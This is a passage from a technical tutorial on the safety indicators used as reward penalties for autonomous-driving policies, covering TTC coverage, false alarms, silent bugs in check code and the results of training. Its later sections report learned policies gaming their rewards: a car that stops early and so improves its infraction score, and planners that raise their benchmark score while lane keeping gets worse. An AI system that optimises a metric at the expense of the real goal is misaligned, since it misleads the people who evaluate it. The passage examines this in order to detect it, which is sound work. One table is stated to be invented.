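TTC covers the most hazards, but it often fires late. In the earlier example, where a lead vehicle brakes 10 metres ahead, it fires too late to prevent the crash even with a 2-second threshold.

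An oncoming car leaves even less time. Two cars driving towards each other at 20 metres per second each are 80 metres apart when TTC reaches 2 seconds. If only the ego vehicle brakes, at 6 metres per second squared, they still collide after about 2.5 seconds. To avoid the collision, the policy has to steer away or have stayed out of the oncoming lane.

TTC assumes constant velocity, so it misses the risk that a standing pedestrian will step into the road. Suppose a pedestrian stands half a metre from the path of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, and starts to cross at 1.5 metres per second when the car is 10 metres away. TTC is infinite until the first step, then drops to 0.7 seconds, by which time the car cannot stop before reaching the pedestrian because it needs 16 metres.

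These results depend on how each check is configured. A TTC check that uses only the car-following formula would never fire for crossing traffic or pedestrians, while one that includes every solid object would fire for debris. Neither TTC nor the blind-spot check would detect a car drifting towards a ditch with no other road user alongside.

### Hidden hazards

A careful driver slows down beside a parked van because somebody might step out from behind it. None of the four indicators measures that risk. If nobody is there, a car passing at 8 metres per second and one passing at 14 both avoid a penalty, so any reward for progress favours the faster car.

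If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one pass in 5,000, the penalty is nearly as rare as a collision penalty. It may also be applied before the policy can see the pedestrian, because the indicator uses the simulator's records. The policy could still learn to slow down near vans, but only if training includes enough of these encounters.

Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, designed a reward function for vehicles approaching a pedestrian crossing that traffic may hide from view. Their program scores three risk factors in the camera image: a pedestrian's position, a crossing that vehicles partly block, and a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and has disappeared. When the combined risk is high enough, the function stops rewarding speed and penalises it near pedestrians. The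 reward can therefore change before anyone is on a collision course. On real recordings, the method flagged some unsafe moments that a human annotator had missed.

### Measuring coverage

A designer can measure coverage, the share of hazards on which at least one indicator fires in time, in four steps:

1. Collect crashes and near-crashes from simulation or real records.
2. Run every indicator over the seconds before each event and note when it first fires.
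3. Calculate the last moment at which hard braking would have prevented the crash. For a near-crash, first work out what would have happened if nobody had reacted.
4. Count the event as covered if any indicator fired before that moment.

How the designer selects the events can determine how many hazards the indicators appear to miss. If the near-crashes come from a search for low TTC, the TTC check will appear to catch nearly all of them. Crashes by a policy trained with the indicators bias the result the other way, because the policy has already learned to avoid many of the hazards that the indicators detect.

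The numbers in the next table are invented. Each column for an indicator gives the number of events on which it fired in time.

| Event | Total | TTC | Headway | Blind-spot | Must-stop | Missed by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle brakes | 60 | 30 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Crossing traffic | 50 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Ego vehicle changes lanes | 30 | 9 | 6 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
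| Debris | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **All events** | **200** | **83** | **54** | **22** | **10** | **76** |

Of the 200 events, 76 (38%) triggered none of the four indicators. The indicator columns add up to 169 detections, more than the 124 events detected, because some events triggered two indicators. With only 200 events, the margin of error on the 38% is about 7 percentage points.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of events. Coverage is 87% for braking lead vehicles and zero for debris, so the same indicators would score much higher in a simulator that produces mostly rear-end conflicts.

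The timing condition in step 4 is essential because TTC falls to zero as two road users touch. Without that condition, a TTC check would count as warning of almost every collision between them, however late it fired. The designer also needs to know how often an indicator fires during safe driving, since one that fired all the time would have perfect coverage.

### Comparisons with real crashes and near-crashes

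In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real events from two American studies that recorded ordinary people's driving. The 100-Car study followed 100 cars for about 2 million miles. The researchers compared 180 dangerous sequences from its crashes and near-crashes with 129 safe ones. They counted only crashes as dangerous events in SHRP2, a much larger study.

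A dangerous sequence counted as missed if a measure gave no warning before the sequence's endpoint, and a warning on a safe sequence counted as a false alarm. Recall is the share of dangerous sequences that a measure detects, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The table gives each measure's precision at a recall of at least 90%, and its longest average lead time at a precision of at least 90%. Time advantage is the margin by which two road users miss each other at a shared point, and the emergency index is based on the braking needed to avoid a conflict.

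| Measure | Precision, 100-Car | Lead time, 100-Car | Precision, SHRP2 | Lead time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65% | 3.3 s | 0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 98% | 2.9 s | 76% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index | 97% | 3.5 s | 70% | 2.1 s |

TTC's precision of 65% is poor, because a measure that flagged every 100-Car sequence as dangerous would have a precision of 58%. When TTC had to detect only 80% of the dangerous sequences, its precision rose to 99%. It therefore worked well on most of the 100-Car events and badly on a minority.

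The 0% precision on SHRP2 probably means that TTC never reached 90% recall at any threshold, since a measure that correctly detects 90% of crashes cannot have a precision of zero. Its precision was also zero at 80% recall, which would mean that TTC gave no usable warning in more than a fifth of the crashes. But Li and colleagues also report a measure of false alarms for TTC over the same range of recall, which should not be possible if TTC never reached that range. The exact share of missed crashes is therefore uncertain.

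All three hand-written measures did worse on SHRP2. The two studies used different equipment and drivers, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to testing only on crashes. The lead times are also optimistic for a training penalty, because they use the best threshold for each set of events, whereas a designer has to choose one in advance.

Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, tested TTC and five other measures on 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-Car study, all but one of them near-crashes. Based on how the driver braked, they classed 28 as high-risk and 57 as lower-risk. TTC needed a threshold of 4.5 seconds to detect all 28 high-risk conflicts. With all 28 detected, precision for the six measures was only about 0.35, compared with 0.33 for flagging every event, so roughly 52 of the 57 lower-risk conflicts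 also triggered a warning.

One event forced the thresholds for TTC and the required braking rate to be so cautious. In that event, both cars were travelling fast at almost the same speed, which is the case a headway check is meant to cover. Neither comparison tested headway, blind-spot or must-stop checks, so the two cannot show how many real crashes all four indicators would miss.

A designer could use simulated crashes to get more events, but simulated crashes may not resemble real crashes. Li and colleagues trained a risk score on simulated conflicts alone and found that it performed close to chance on real driving.

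### How often human drivers trigger the checks

An indicator gives a false alarm when it fires on safe, lawful driving. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely. It argues that such measures are reliable for ranking encounters by severity, but not for estimating absolute risk.

Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, counted how often people cross common safety thresholds in four collections of recorded traffic. Cars with onboard sensors recorded Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, and drones recorded DeepUrban. The researchers divided the recordings into 11-second scenes and flagged each road user who crossed a threshold. The table gives the share flagged in each collection, using the training part where there is one.

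| Rule and threshold | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above 14 m/s | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² | 9.57% | 1.32% | 11.66% | 0.00% |
| TTC below 2 s | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Less than 1.5 m from a pedestrian at a crossing | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Less than 1.5 m to the side of a cyclist | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
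| Crossing a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |

These rates mix false alarms with real violations. Crossing a solid line is normally illegal, even when it is a safe way around a parked van. The speed threshold is based on urban limits in the US and Germany, so it would wrongly flag lawful driving on roads with higher limits. Much of the acceleration figure is probably sensor noise, since braking at 6 metres per second squared is close to an emergency stop and the more precise drone data contain almost no braking that hard.

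A TTC threshold of 2 seconds rarely flags human driving, partly because Kurenkov and colleagues projected vehicles along the paths they later took and allowed for acceleration. This avoids the false alarms that straight-line projection causes on bends. The threshold affects the rate even more. Median TTC in the four collections was 6 to 7 seconds, so the 7-second threshold that Zhu and colleagues used for motorway traffic would flag at least about half of the encounters.

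The study has no rule for headway, blind spots or stop signs. The roadside measurements described earlier suggest that headway is the main source of penalties for ordinary driving.

### What frequent penalties teach

If a trip lasts 300 time steps and a headway check fires on 20% of them in ordinary traffic, each trip brings 60 penalties. If a dangerous approach happens on one trip in 1,000 and brings 10 penalties, dangerous approaches add an average of 0.01 penalties per trip. Ordinary driving would then account for 6,000 times as many penalties as dangerous approaches, so the policy would gain most by changing how it drives in ordinary traffic.

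The policy may leave very long gaps, drive slowly or wait at junctions when a person would go. Some of these changes make driving safer, but a car moving much slower than surrounding traffic is a hazard to others.

Reducing the weight gets the car moving again, but it also reduces the penalty for the dangerous approach. Lowering the threshold or using a graded penalty that stays small for mild violations is usually better. A limit on the violation rate has a similar problem. If careful human driving triggers an indicator on 20% of steps, a 1% limit forces the policy to drive very differently from people.

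NAVSIM's extended score does not penalise a policy for violations that the recorded driver also committed. This removes many false alarms, but it also excuses the policy when the driver's violation was a real mistake.

### Counting only at-fault collisions

Designers sometimes narrow coverage on purpose, as NAVSIM does by counting only at-fault collisions.

This is partly because of how these simulators move the other traffic. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark, cites earlier work in which the vast majority of simulation failures happened because other vehicles did not react to the ego vehicle and, for example, drove into it. Penalising the policy for these collisions would teach it to avoid a fault in the simulator.

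However, the ego vehicle can also cause a rear-end crash. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) notes that when a driver brakes hard after a warning, the vehicles behind may have to do the same, which creates more near-crashes. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, with a car 15 metres behind at the same speed, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared for no reason. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after 1.3 seconds, the reaction delay used in that study, the car hits the ego vehicle with a speed difference of 7.8 metres per second. A filter that excludes every rear-end collision would not penalise the policy for this braking.

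### Other cars that do not react

In non-reactive replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Suppose the human driver in a recording travelled at 15 metres per second with a car following 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the policy drives at 13 metres per second instead, the replayed car hits the ego vehicle after 10 seconds.

Replay can also hide hazards. A car that gave way to the human driver will slow down at the same moment in the replay, even if the policy arrives later and gives it no reason to yield. If the policy forces its way into a gap, no other car brakes or swerves in response, so the simulation doesn't show the danger this would have caused to the traffic behind.

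The alternative is to let the other cars react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan's reactive cars, which use the Intelligent Driver Model to set their acceleration from their speed, the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. Letting cars react reduces false collisions and allows scenes to run longer. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded movements because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

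Reactive traffic can also introduce false collisions. Jaeger and colleagues tested a controller that follows the human driver's recorded path in nuPlan. It scored 93.5 overall and 98.8 for avoiding collisions with replayed traffic, but 80.3 and 85.6 with reactive traffic. The scores fell because the other cars no longer moved as they had during the recording, not because the human's driving was more dangerous.

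*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with a learned model of how drivers react. On one set of scenes, the recorded human driving scored 75.9 with the formula and 94.3 with the learned model. In one example, a car controlled by the formula always took the right of way at a junction, while one controlled by the learned model yielded, as a person might. But on a harder set of scenes, the learned model lowered the score of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed from 75.2 to 67.3. Changing the simulated traffic can therefore change which driving gets penalised, even if the indicators stay the same.

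### Why recordings contain so few bad outcomes

Designers can count false alarms on recorded driving, but they can't count many misses, because hardly any recordings end in a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that dangerous events are rare on public roads, staging them is risky, and the drivers of the recording vehicles resolve most conflicts before they become serious. Even when a recording contains a risky moment, what follows is almost always safe. The data therefore have survivorship bias, because they show mainly the encounters that ended well.

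The bias can mislead a designer who uses recordings to set a threshold. Suppose TTC falls below 1.5 seconds 1,000 times in the recordings and no crash follows. Many of those encounters may have ended safely only because somebody braked, so the warnings were not necessarily false alarms. A policy early in training may not brake, so the same situation is more dangerous for it than the recordings suggest.

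The same bias affects world models, which learn to predict how a driving scene will develop. The 2026 paper tested two of them, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from shortly before real accidents. Every clip led to a collision, but the models often predicted none. A TTC check applied to such a prediction during training could pass a dangerous plan even if the check was coded correctly. The paper's own model, whose training data included 6,194 crash clips, predicted collisions more faithfully.

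Another approach is to estimate crash risk from near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that a measure with a threshold can identify near misses but cannot by itself show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory estimates that likelihood by fitting a curve to the most severe values of a measure such as TTC and extending it to the point of collision. One group used this method to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from data that automated vehicles recorded.

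Such an estimate assumes that crashes develop like near misses but go further, an assumption Johnsson and Laureshyn dispute. It also needs a measure that responds to the hazard. A TTC check that covers only road users produces no values for debris, so there is nothing to extrapolate from.

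## Checks that fail without an error

When an indicator returns zero, the result can mean three different things. The table shows them for a must-stop check at a junction.

| Situation | What zero means | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| There is a stop sign, and the car stopped | safe | 0 |
| There is no stop sign | not applicable | 0 |
| There is a stop sign that the map lacks, and the car drove through | not evaluated | 0 |

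The reward is a single number, so the policy receives the same signal in all three cases, and in the third that signal is wrong. This differs from a hazard that a correct check does not cover, because the designer wrote a rule for this situation and has no reason to think it isn't working. Training continues as usual, and the reward may rise because the policy receives fewer penalties.

When a stop sign is missing from the check's map, the effect on the policy depends on what it observes. If the policy uses the same map, the junction looks like one without a sign, and nothing in its input indicates that it should stop. If it uses camera images, it sees similar signs but is penalized for running only some of them. By the earlier stop-sign calculation, a check that misses 30% of violations needs a 43% larger penalty to make stopping worthwhile.

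### Missing signs and vehicles

A must-stop check begins with a lookup:

```python
sign = next_stop_sign(route)
if sign is None:
    return 0
```

If the stop-sign lookup returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing there", the check returns a penalty of 0. That is correct on a road without stop signs, but the check also returns 0 when the map is missing a real sign or stores it under a label that the lookup doesn't search for.

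The proposed code change *fix query for stopsigns to support default lanelet2 map* concerns mapping software for Lanelet2, an open map format. A function in the software finds the stop lines that belong to stop signs. It searched for the label "stop_sign", but Lanelet2's default labels can differ by country, so it could return an empty result without an error. The fix lets users enter their own country's label, but entering the wrong one could still give an empty result.

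The map also has to link the sign to its stop line and the stop line to a lane. In *Vehicle not stopping at stop line when using OpenPlanner with lanelet2 map*, Patrick N. (2020) asked on a robotics forum why a planner drove a simulated car past a stop line. Someone replied by first asking whether the map had those links. If they were missing, a must-stop check that relied on them would also miss the stop line, and so would not penalise the planner's mistake.

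Recorded datasets change too. nuPlan's changelog lists an October 2022 data release with improved route plans and traffic-light status. It doesn't describe the earlier faults, but the same red-light check could give different results on the two versions.

The lookup for a lead vehicle has the same weakness:

```python
lead = min(vehicles_ahead, key=distance, default=None)
if lead is None:
    return 0
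```

An empty road and an undetected vehicle both produce `None`. This is mainly a problem with recorded traffic, where the list of vehicles comes from sensors and a lorry can hide the car in front of it. A simulator's list can also have gaps. According to the changelog for ScenarioRunner, the package that contains CARLA's infraction tests, version 0.9.15 changed how it registers vehicles "to avoid returning None during the first frame".

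### Wrong lanes and masked entries

Once the code has a list of vehicles, it has to select those in the right lane:

```python
same_lane = [v for v in vehicles if v.lane_id == ego.lane_id]
```

Many maps divide roads into segments and give the lanes new identifiers in each one. This can cause a headway check to miss the car ahead if it only considers vehicles with the ego vehicle's lane identifier. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 10 metres per second with a 10-metre gap, and both cars are 4.5 metres long. When the lead car's centre enters the next segment, its lane identifier changes, and the check excludes it until the ego vehicle's centre reaches the boundary 1.45 seconds later. During that time, a check with a 2-second threshold returns zero, although the headway is only 1 second. Segments often begin and end at junctions, where many conflicts occur.

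Programs that train neural networks often store vehicles in a table of fixed size and fill the unused rows with zeros, which is called padding. The code has to exclude these rows, or it would treat them as real vehicles. It does so with a mask, a list of which rows count:

```python
valid = speed > 0
cost = (penalty * valid).sum() / max(valid.sum(), 1)
```

This mask removes the padding, but it also removes every stationary vehicle, so the check never fires for a car stopped at the back of a queue. The second line averages the penalty over the valid rows. If no row is valid, it divides 0 by 1 and returns 0, the same result as when the code checks every vehicle and finds no danger.

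In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that learns from recorded human driving, with six rule costs added to its training objective. They mask out padded vehicles, invalid map points and any time step without a valid speed limit, then average most of the costs over what remains. Masking out those time steps is reasonable, since the code cannot test for speeding without a limit. But a plan to drive at 30 metres per second along a street with no recorded limit would add nothing to the speeding cost.

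### Reversed subtraction and undefined values

The next error is the one in Zhu and colleagues' printed equations for time-to-collision (TTC):

```python
closing = v_lead - v_ego    # reversed
ttc = gap / closing
fires = 0 <= ttc < 3
```

If the sign of the relative speed is reversed, a time-to-collision check fires only when the lead vehicle is pulling away. The mistake may not show up in the total number of penalties. In steady traffic, gaps open about as often as they close, so the reversed check can fire nearly as often as a correct one.

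A time-to-collision check can also miss a violation when its value is undefined. Time-to-collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed, and both are zero if the vehicles touch while moving at the same speed. Numerical libraries such as PyTorch return NaN ("not a number") when they divide zero by zero. The comparison `ttc < 3` is false for NaN, so the check reports no violation at the moment of contact. A missing position or speed stored as NaN has the same effect, because nearly all arithmetic with NaN gives NaN.

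A check written as `not (ttc >= 3)` fires when `ttc` is NaN, whereas `ttc < 3` does not, although the two are equivalent for ordinary numbers. Some programs replace NaN with a large number before the comparison to keep training stable, and both forms then treat missing data as "no danger".

### Violations between time steps

A simulator reports the scene only at fixed intervals, so a short violation can fall between two of them. Take a red-light check that fires when the car's outline touches the stop line:

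```python
fires = light_is_red and outline.touches(stop_line)
```

With steps of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 6 metres per step. If the car is 4.5 metres long, there is a 1.5-metre gap between its outlines at consecutive steps. The stop line falls in that gap on a quarter of crossings, and the check misses them. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the outlines overlap and the check misses none. The code can avoid the problem at any step length by testing the whole strip of road that the car covered since the last step.

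*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated two-legged robot that must not exceed a speed of 2.34 at any point in a step, but whose observation contains only its speed at the end of the step. A language model wrote the check for violations. The check first flagged speeds from 5% below the limit and detected 98 of 100 known violations. With a 10% margin it detected 99. In the remaining case, the robot exceeded the limit during the step but finished more than 10% below it. The last version used a 15% margin. A wider margin catches more such cases but also flags more safe movement. Recording the highest speed within each step would remove the cause.

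### A distance cutoff that overrides the TTC threshold

Two settings that are each reasonable can silence a check when combined. For example, a check might fire when TTC is below 4 seconds but ignore any vehicle more than 20 metres away to save computation.

| Closing speed | Distance at a TTC of 4 s | Warning left by the cutoff | Braking needed from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 4 s | 0.6 m/s² |
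| 10 m/s | 40 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 80 m | 1 s | 10 m/s² |

At closing speeds above 5 metres per second, the distance cutoff determines when the check fires, and the 4-second threshold has no effect. As closing speed rises, the warning time gets shorter even though the car needs more distance to brake.

Ye and colleagues use both the 4-second TTC threshold and the 20-metre limit, but their planner can get more than 1 or 2 seconds of warning because they apply the collision rule to every future step of the planned path. If the plan leads to a crash in three seconds, the two vehicles come within 20 metres at some later step, and the rule penalises the plan there. The 4-second threshold is one part of a soft gate, a weight that changes smoothly with distance, closing speed, TTC and the shortfall in clearance, while the 20-metre limit is a hard cutoff.

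That cutoff does conflict with the paper's own formula for a safe distance:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = 0.5 + 0.8\,c + \frac{c^2}{2 \times 4}$$

Here *c* is the closing speed, 0.8 is a time allowance in seconds and 4 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. The safe distance is 21 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and 66.5 metres at 20. If two vehicles are 40 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second at some step of the plan, the formula gives a shortfall of 26.5 metres, but the cutoff sets the cost for that step to zero. The formula and the cutoff start to conflict at a closing speed of about 9.7 metres per second.

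The planner was still safer than the one it was built on. On a difficult set of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the collision score rose from 87.0 to 92.1 and the TTC score from 79.8 to 83.5. The paper doesn't compare different cutoffs, so it isn't clear whether a longer one would have helped.

### Faults in CARLA's and NAVSIM's own code

Widely used infraction tests have also had faults. According to CARLA's changelog, ScenarioRunner 0.9.10 fixed a function in the red-light test that did not work properly and a collision test that ignored multiple collisions with objects in the scene. Version 0.9.9 had earlier fixed overcounting in the collision test, which recorded one collision several times if it pushed the vehicle a long way. The changelog doesn't state how many violations the red-light test missed or wrongly reported. A policy trained with these tests could have received different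 rewards for the same driving before and after each update.

NAVSIM's faults involve its human filter, the rule in the extended score that excuses a violation if the recorded driver also committed it. The formula in Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* applies this filter to all nine sub-scores, including time-to-collision.

The filter didn't always remove the penalty. NAVSIM's changelog for September 2025 reports a bug in which the filter did not correctly exclude two intermediate results, the product of the multipliers and the weighted terms. This kind of fault can leave the total at 0 even though every sub-score is 1, for example if the program multiplies the sub-scores before changing an excused 0 to 1.

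The filter can also excuse violations that the human driver never committed. To score a plan, NAVSIM converts both the planned path and the recorded human path into simulated drives, called rollouts. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) audited NAVSIM 2.2 and found that the rollouts could diverge depending on the installed versions of supporting software. They traced the problem to a velocity calculation that both rollouts share.

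Suppose the human driver stayed on the road, but the faulty calculation sends the simulated human car off it. The human's drivable-area score is now 0, so the filter gives the planner a 1, meaning no violation, even if the planner's own path leaves the road. Wei and colleagues reproduced the divergence on 32 fixed scenes with a fresh installation that followed the public instructions. The fault is easy to trigger, but we can't tell from 32 scenes how many published scores or trained planners it has affected.

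### What each defence can catch

Designers can guard against silent failures mainly by adding a third output value for "unknown", running the check on test scenes with known answers, removing inputs on purpose, and setting an alarm on how often the check fires.

| Fault | Third output value | Test scenes | Removed inputs | Firing-rate alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign missing from the map | no | only if they use the real map | show whether a gap goes unreported | yes, if compared map by map |
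| Vehicle not detected | only if the detector reports a gap | only if they use real detections | show whether a gap goes unreported | if misses are common |
| Wrong lane | no | yes | no | if errors are common |
| Mask too broad | if the code counts what it masks | yes | no | if errors are common |
| Reversed subtraction | no | yes | no | unlikely |
| Undefined value | yes | yes | yes | if errors are common |
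| Violation between steps | no | yes, at high speed | no | unlikely |

### A third output value

The most direct defence is to stop using zero for missing data:

```python
def ttc_check(gap, closing):
    if isnan(gap) or isnan(closing):
        return UNKNOWN
    if gap <= 0:
        return VIOLATION
    if closing <= 0:
        return NO_VIOLATION
    return VIOLATION if gap / closing < 3 else NO_VIOLATION
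```

When the check covers several vehicles, one violation makes the combined result a violation. If there is no violation but any result is unknown, the combined result is unknown. The check reports "no violation" only if it could evaluate every vehicle.

The training program still has to handle unknown results. Counting them as zero gives the policy the same wrong signal as before, although the designer can now see how often they occur. Counting them as violations teaches the policy to avoid places with poor data, which may have nothing to do with safety. Leaving those steps out of the policy update is probably the best choice when unknown results are rare. If they cluster at junctions, however, the policy gets little training where it needs it most, and the designer should repair the data instead.

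### Test scenes and removed inputs

A test scene is a small situation whose correct result the designer has worked out by hand. Scenes are most useful in pairs that differ in one detail. The examples assume a TTC threshold of 3 seconds.

| Should fire | Should not fire | Fault that the pair exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle 10 m ahead and 5 m/s slower | Same gap, lead vehicle 5 m/s faster | Reversed subtraction |
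| Ego vehicle at 14 m/s, stationary vehicle 20 m ahead | Same speed, empty road | Mask that removes stationary vehicles |
| Slow vehicle just past a segment boundary, in the ego vehicle's lane | Same vehicle in the next lane | Wrong lane |
| Car crosses a stop line at 20 m/s on red | Same crossing on green | Violation between steps |

The designer should repeat the last pair from several starting positions, because whether an outline lands on the line depends on where the car starts.

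Designers can also test a check by adding violations to recorded driving. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined a score for how closely simulated driving resembles human driving. She made 32 copies of a recorded path and inserted artificial collisions, either many in one copy or one in each of several copies. The score recorded only whether each copy contained a collision, so a copy with one brief contact could get the same result as a copy with a series of crashes.

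Hand-made scenes usually give the check its data directly, so they don't test the map or the detector. To test those, the designer can take a recorded scene in which the check fires, delete one input, and rerun the check. If the deleted input is a vehicle's speed, the result should be "unknown". If it is a stop sign, the result will probably be zero, because the check can't tell a deleted sign from a road without one. In that case, the map needs a separate audit, for instance against signs detected in camera images.

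Wei and colleagues recommend a related test for whole scores, which they call a blind probe: running a policy that cannot observe other road users. If this policy scores as well as one that can, the score is not measuring how a car responds to traffic. They also recommend publishing software versions, reporting how often the filter overwrites a result, and testing whether the rollouts are stable.

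### Alarms on firing rates

A firing-rate alarm compares how often a check fires with how often it should. If a stop-sign check fired on 5% of crossings last week and on none after a map update, something is probably wrong with the new map.

Each check needs its own expected violation rate because some violations are much more common than others. In simulated driving with Ye and colleagues' planner, 6.9% of planning steps were followed by speeding within eight seconds, 4.1% by a low time-to-collision within two seconds, and only 0.013% by excessive acceleration, braking or steering within eight seconds.

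Rare events make it hard to interpret silence. If a check should fire with probability *p* at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance that it never fires in *n* of them is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a working check should fire on 2% of stop-sign crossings, the chance that it never fires falls below 5% after about 150 crossings. A check that should fire on 0.013% of steps needs about 23,000 steps to reach the same level, and more in practice because neighbouring steps are similar.

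A check also fires less often as the policy improves, so if it stops firing late in training, the policy may have learned the rule or the check may have broken. Designers can find out which by running the checks on a fixed set of drives that includes some deliberately bad ones. The firing rates on that set should stay the same after a change to the code, the map or the software versions, unless the change was meant to alter them.

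A safety score can also improve because the car drives less, if violations are not divided by the distance driven. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, on CARLA routes that average 12.4 kilometres. They programmed a car to stop for good after about 1.5 kilometres. Its infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation, rose from 0.04 to 0.43. The share of the route completed fell from 69% to 11%, yet the overall driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The checks had nothing to evaluate on the road the car never reached, so that road counted as free of violations.

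Zimmerlin and colleagues propose scoring violations per kilometre driven. For an alarm, the designer should instead divide violations by the number of times the check could run, and monitor that number too. If a car passes 1,000 stop signs but its map lacks half of them, the check runs only 500 times. It may flag violations at 5% of those signs, which looks normal, but the drop from 1,000 runs to 500 reveals the fault.

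### A generated check that fired too rarely

Xue and colleagues built a firing-rate test into their training method. A language model writes a cost function from a description of the task and the safety rule. The function returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. In one task, a robot must push a box while staying more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not touching pillars.

To pass testing, each function must fire on every known unsafe sample (up to 100) and on between 10% and 30% of the known safe samples. Xue and colleagues require these false alarms because they want the function to flag positions close to a violation, so that the policy learns to turn back early.

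The first function marked samples as unsafe within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar. It marked only 2% of the safe samples as unsafe, so the program requested a more conservative version. The next version used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and marked 40%, which was too many. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres. If no version passes within ten attempts, the program keeps the one that comes closest.

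The feedback seems to have helped. Over 17 robot tasks, the trained policies' average violation score was 1.45 without feedback and 0.60 with up to ten rounds of it, on a scale where 1 or less counts as safe. The average reward barely changed. The feedback didn't help on every task, and on one the violation score rose from 0.86 to 0.96.

All of these tasks involve simulated robots, and the 10–30% range would not suit every driving check. In Kurenkov and colleagues' recordings of human traffic, a 2-second TTC threshold flagged fewer than 0.5% of road users. The threshold would have to be much higher for the check to flag 10% of safe driving.

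A check can also fire at a plausible rate but on the wrong cases. The robot's observation ends with 48 numbers, 16 each for the distances to hazards, pillars and the box. A function that read the box's numbers instead of the pillars' could still mark 20% of safe samples as unsafe, because the robot is often close to the box it is pushing. The 100 unsafe samples would expose the mistake only if they included a robot touching a pillar while away from both the box and the hazards. The generated function raises an error if the observation has fewer than 48 numbers, but not if the numbers are in the wrong order.

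## What trained policies do under these penalties

An indicator can pass every test scene and still fail to make the trained policy safer. The policy may learn to avoid the hazard as intended, to avoid it but drive worse in some other way, or to avoid the penalty while the hazard remains. A single study can show more than one of these results.

### Car following and safety cages

Zhu and colleagues' 2019 car-following policy, a well-known early example, controlled only the car's acceleration, behind lead vehicles that repeated their recorded motion. Time-to-collision (TTC) fell below 5 seconds in 8% of the events, compared with 35% for the human drivers in the recordings. The policy kept a headway of 1 to 2 seconds, so it didn't achieve this by dropping far back.

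The policy improved on time-to-collision (TTC), the quantity used in the reward's penalty. But the test also used TTC, so the result doesn't show whether the policy would crash less often. The comparison with human drivers also doesn't isolate the effect of the TTC penalty. That would require a second policy trained on the same reward without the penalty.

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) used limits on TTC and headway as supervision. When either value fell below its limit, a rule-based controller braked the car, and the policy also learned from the intervention. Policies trained this way learned faster and drove more safely. Some networks with constrained or poorly chosen settings learned to drive safely only with the controller. The improvement can't be attributed solely to learning from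 the interventions, because the controller also prevented crashes during training, which changed the situations that the policy learned from.

### Planners trained on the NAVSIM score

*When the Score Becomes the Target* tests whether planners drive better after training on a benchmark score. It compares released planners before and after reinforcement learning, where the earlier version of each had learned by imitating human driving. For DiffusionDrive, the comparison is between two released versions, so other changes may have contributed to any difference.

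The table shows results on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. PDMS is the benchmark's original score. Heading jitter measures, in radians, how unevenly the planned path turns, and lower is better.

| Planner | PDMS | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
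| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

PDMS rose for all five planners. Four of them kept to their lane less well and their planned paths were less even, and three drove in the wrong direction more often. Qwen-Drive's small drop in direction compliance could be due to chance.

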